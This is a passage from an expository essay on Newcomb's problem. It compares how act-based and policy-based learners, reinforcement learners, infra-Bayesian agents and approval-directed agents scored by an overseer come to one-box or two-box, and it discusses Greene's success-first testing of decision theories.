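Someone who relies only on the first row will give up smoking without benefiting from it. Vassend calls this reasoning naive EDT. Sophisticated EDT holds fixed whatever confounds the act with the outcome, which here means using the two lower rows. On his account, Eells and Jeffrey both did this in effect, Eells by holding fixed the smoker's craving and Jeffrey by holding fixed what the agent has decided.

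But an agent who applies the same remedy to the predictor's ledger loses the million. When he sorts the 1,000 players by what she predicted, he finds that the two-boxers in each group got $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so he takes both boxes. To justify sorting the patients but not the players, he has to explain why the gene differs from the prediction. One-boxers have mostly explained this by how the agent's own deciding relates to the gene and to the prediction. So he can get the million from a ledger without a model of himself, but he may need such a model to defend taking one box while also smoking.

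### When the predictor tracks the act

An agent without a ledger could make one by playing many rounds, though this departs from the usual problem. Neal, for example, requires that players care only about the money from a single round, which he thinks probably means that nobody may play twice. Someone who expected to play again might take one box today so that the predictor will expect it tomorrow, and CDT could recommend this. We can exclude that motive by assuming that the learner cares only about the current round and uses earlier rounds only as evidence.

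He keeps two numbers, his average winnings after taking one box and his average winnings after taking both. He usually chooses the act with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. Suppose that the predictor foresees the act he actually performs 99% of the time, including his occasional experiments. The averages will then approach

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

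These figures don't depend on how often he chooses each act, so once he has tried both often enough, he will settle on taking one box.

The law of effect is psychologists' name for the tendency to repeat whatever was followed by a reward. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) points out that an agent who follows it in a series of similar problems ends up acting on EDT. Oesterheld considers the proof trivial but says the result often surprises people. The agent compares only what happened after each choice, without considering what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which nobody can test.

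A learner who compares what he received with what the other choice would have paid could do much worse. Researchers often judge a learning method by this difference, called regret. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) instead defines only the reward that the agent obtains, partly because minimising regret can require an agent to minimise his rewards. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner who holds the contents of the box fixed in this comparison regrets $1,000 every time he takes one box and nothing when he takes both. He avoids regret by taking both boxes in every round, and averages $11,000.

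### When the predictor tracks the policy

The predictor may not be able to foresee each act. Suppose that the agent is a program that takes one box with probability p and uses a random number to choose. The predictor has read the code, so she knows p, but she can't foresee the random number. She fills the opaque box with probability p, by a separate random draw. On average, the two acts then pay

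one box: 1,000,000 × p
both boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is ahead by $1,000 at every value of p. To find what the whole policy pays, we weight each act by how often the program performs it:

p × 1,000,000 × p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000 × p + 1,000) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p).

| p | Average after one box | Average after both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
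| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

(A program with p = 0 never takes one box and a program with p = 1 never takes both, so two of these averages describe what an occasional experiment would pay.)

Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.99. Taking both boxes has paid $1,000 more on average, so he lowers p. The predictor then fills the box less often and both averages fall, but taking both boxes still averages $1,000 more. He keeps lowering p until he almost always takes both boxes and gets about $1,000. Skyrms's agent also moved toward taking both boxes, but did so by reasoning about his own act credences. This learner has no such credences, only two averages and a rule for adjusting p.

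Raising p by 0.01 costs the learner an average of $10 per round, because he gives up $1,000 in one more round out of a hundred. It also gains him an average of $10,000 per round, because the predictor fills the box in one more round out of a hundred. His mistake, if it is one, is to compare acts only under his current policy. That comparison includes the $10 loss but misses the $10,000 gain, since the predictor's response raises the averages for both acts equally.

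He can find the better policy by recording his winnings differently. If he tries p = 0, 0.5, 0.99 and 1 for a thousand rounds each and records a single average for each setting, he will get roughly the last column of the table and choose p = 1. This is how a learner can do the equivalent of choosing the best policy in advance, though he still has no theory of why the settings differ.

Selection can produce one-boxers even if no individual program learns. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of programs that always one-box and programs that always two-box, and someone copies each program in proportion to its winnings. After one generation, the one-boxers will outnumber the two-boxers by a thousand to one. None of these programs represents anything about itself or the others.

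However, the search has to include the right policy. In the version of the problem that Gardner printed, the predictor also leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to choose at random. Every policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 then pays only $1,000 × (1 − p), which falls as p rises, and the payoff jumps to $1,000,000 at p = 1. A learner who adjusts p in small steps will therefore move away from the million, as will anyone who keeps experimenting, and both do worse than the man with the fixed habit.

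### What reinforcement learners can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the second kind of predictor in general. Reinforcement learning trains programs by reward. In its standard setting, a Markov decision process, the reward and the next situation depend on the present situation and the act. Bell and colleagues also let them depend directly on the agent's policy.

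Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If engineers choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which, careful driving may look better because it prevents accidents. But once many such cars are on the road and are known to drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off. Careful driving is then slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

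The usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the act with fixed accuracy, needs no new theory. Bell and colleagues say an ordinary decision process can represent it, provided the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They consider a predictor that reads the agent's policy more realistic for AI systems, because such a system can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

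The learners in the paper estimate the value of each act in each situation and mostly choose acts with high estimates. They don't have a model of the environment or of themselves. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it tries something else. A "softmax" learner gives every act some probability and favours acts with higher estimates more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls.

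The main theorem concerns a learner who increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if his policy settles down. If the policy settles, it must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is at least as good as any alternative, given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on one-boxing, although it is the best policy. Jeffrey's agent met the same condition by supposing that he had already decided, but the learner doesn't have to suppose anything, because his estimates are averages from rounds that he played under his current policy.

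The theorem assumes that the learner keeps finding out what the other act pays. If he stops experimenting, the acts he still uses need only have equal value. A policy of always performing the same act meets this condition automatically, so one-boxing becomes possible again. A learner who stopped early, after a lucky run with one box, could then keep his million, in effect out of habit.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an epsilon-greedy learner never divides its choices evenly. Bell and colleagues construct another problem, with three acts, in which softmax learners can also fail to reach the ratifiable policy. The only such policy gives each act a probability of one third, but a learner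 near it tends to move away. Under certain assumptions about how the learner learns, its policy almost surely never settles.

The experiments test convergence in other problems. In one version of Death in Damascus, the traveller gets 0 if Death finds him in Damascus, 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo, and 10 if he escapes. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found it when the temperature fell slowly enough. The plot of success against cooling speed uses 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each of many speeds, and 510,000 runs at some speeds.

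In another experiment, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as he does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, and no policy does better on average. But a learner who always plays rock will notice that paper would have won and switch. In the runs that Bell and colleagues plotted, the epsilon-greedy learners moved from one act to another in longer and longer cycles. They conjecture that neither kind of learner settles down in this game.

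These results don't show that learning from rewards generally leads to two-boxing. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier work, including a 2001 paper by Albert and Heiner, mostly assigned values to policies instead of acts, and that such learners usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. They also mention a newer method in which the learner predicts his payoff as a function of his policy. In principle this would avoid the problem, though they don't know how practical it is. A learner who makes such predictions has a very limited model of himself, in which his policy affects the payoff, but the learner who tries four settings and keeps the best doesn't need even this limited model.

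### Learning with a worst case in view

A later approach also evaluates whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working infra-Bayesian agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them, which can go badly wrong if none of the hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It judges each policy by how well it does under the hypothesis that is worst for it, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

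Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy lies between 0.9 and 0.99. One-boxing pays least at 0.9, averaging $900,000, while two-boxing pays least at 0.99, averaging $11,000. The agent compares these worst cases and takes one box. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent also chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperformed agents that used classical decision theories.

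The infra-Bayesian agent's one-boxing depends on its hypotheses as well as its caution. Those hypotheses specify what will be in the box under each policy. A causal theorist who judges each option by its least favourable set of probabilities is just as cautious, but his hypotheses concern what is already in the box, so he takes both boxes. The program also contains a world model that describes the type of environment the agent is in. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent with suitable hypotheses will one-box, but weaker evidence that an agent could learn from its winnings that it needs such hypotheses.

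### When somebody else keeps the score

A learner's reward may come from an overseer instead of directly from the boxes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose only aim is a high score from its overseer. The overseer wants money, and the score is her estimate of how much the agent has made. The agent uses one decision theory to choose an act, and the overseer may use another to evaluate it.

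Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees the winnings before she gives the score. Her decision theory then makes no difference, because she can count the money. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, because he reasons that this will add $1,000 to whatever she counts, while an agent who follows EDT takes one.

Now suppose she never sees the money and knows only which act the agent performed. If she uses EDT, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The agent's act causes the score, so even an agent who follows CDT takes one box. If she uses CDT, she scores taking both 1,000 higher, and even an agent who follows EDT takes both.

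| What the overseer sees | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the act | One box | Both boxes |

The CDT agent in the bottom row gets the million without a decision node, a special kind of dependence or any doubt about whether he is a copy. He reasons causally about a score that his act causes. The case for one-boxing still has to be made, however, because the overseer needs a reason to use EDT.

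Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees that the ordinary conditional probability gives the most accurate estimate of his winnings. But if she scores him on that basis, she trains him to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train him to take both boxes, she has to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision, so his result doesn't show what an agent would do while it is still learning. It does imply that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail must have her give her score before she observes the outcome, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the act and the outcome, the designers have to make her decision theory and the agent's agree.

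### Testing decision theories by experiment

If payoffs can train an agent, perhaps they can also settle which decision theory is right. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene proposes that decision theorists should test theories the way scientists test medicines. They should find out how well a theory brings about what its users value, instead of deducing the theory from axioms that seem self-evident. These tests are thought experiments, because the theories have to work in situations that may never arise.

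In his procedure, the experimenter first describes all the agent's beliefs that are relevant to the decision. She then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that an agent who thinks the predictor is 99% reliable really faces one that is. Finally, she works out the average results. The second step is needed because in decision theory, what is rational usually depends on the agent's beliefs, but winnings depend on the situation the agent is actually in.

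The experimenter must also choose what to vary. If she varies the act, she holds fixed everything that the act doesn't cause, including the prediction, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory, she has to start the experiment when the agent can adopt one, before the predictor examines him. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then usually get $1,000,000, and agents whose theory recommends taking both usually get $1,000. In the smoking-gene case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the gene, so smoking does better in both experiments. By varying theories, the experimenter thus gets the answers that many people want, taking one box and smoking, using only ordinary causal reasoning.

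Greene also reaches less popular conclusions, such as that when both boxes are transparent, the theory that does best recommends leaving the visible $1,000 behind. EDT and CDT both fail this test, which is why she thinks the wealth of EDT's followers in the original problem doesn't vindicate their theory.

He adds conditions to keep the test fair. Agents must have accurate beliefs and enough time and ability to calculate, and the rewards must not depend directly on which theory someone follows. A demon who kills everyone who believes in CDT would not show that CDT is a bad theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug would not show that the drug is useless. Newcomb's predictor meets the last condition because she rewards anyone she predicts will one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

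The test is limited when a habit is inborn. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory he adopts can influence it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. The inborn one-boxer still gets his million, but on this view he deserves no credit for it.

Timing also causes trouble for the theories that Greene examines. McClennen's resolute agent needs a warning before the prediction. Meacham's proposal removes this need by having agents follow the strategy they would have chosen with their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence. But if they assess strategies causally, the best one depends on the probability, given no evidence, that the prediction is still in the future. Greene calculates that if the predictor is nearly perfect, the theory recommends taking both boxes when this probability is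 below 0.001, and he doubts that anyone could say what the probability is. He finds none of the existing theories entirely satisfactory.

A two-boxer has the more basic objection that choosing whether to vary acts or theories settles the answer before the experiment begins. Greene largely accepts this, and thinks it shows what the two sides have been disagreeing about. He varies theories because rationality, in his view, shouldn't be a handicap. He thinks that if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. But this is close to the taunt about riches, and a two-boxer can still give Lewis's reply. A causal theorist can also accept every result of the second experiment and say that it measures which theory is good to have, not which act is rational.

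The forum discussion *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives a comic version of the worry. It imagines a Floating Decision Theory, which advises someone falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this doesn't support the theory, because floating isn't an option. Two-boxers think a million dollars is equally unavailable to someone whose box is empty. One-boxers will answer that the cases differ because, although nobody has ever floated to the ground, people who take one box leave with a million nearly every time.

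Medical researchers face a mild form of the same ambiguity. They can test a pill or test the advice to take it, and the two trials may give different results, but they can run and report both. The two learners who faced the policy-reading predictor also measured different things, using the same boxes. One recorded his winnings by act and found that taking both boxes was better by $1,000. The other recorded them by policy and found that always taking one box was better by $999,000. Both kept accurate records, and more rounds would only have made each of them more confident in his result.
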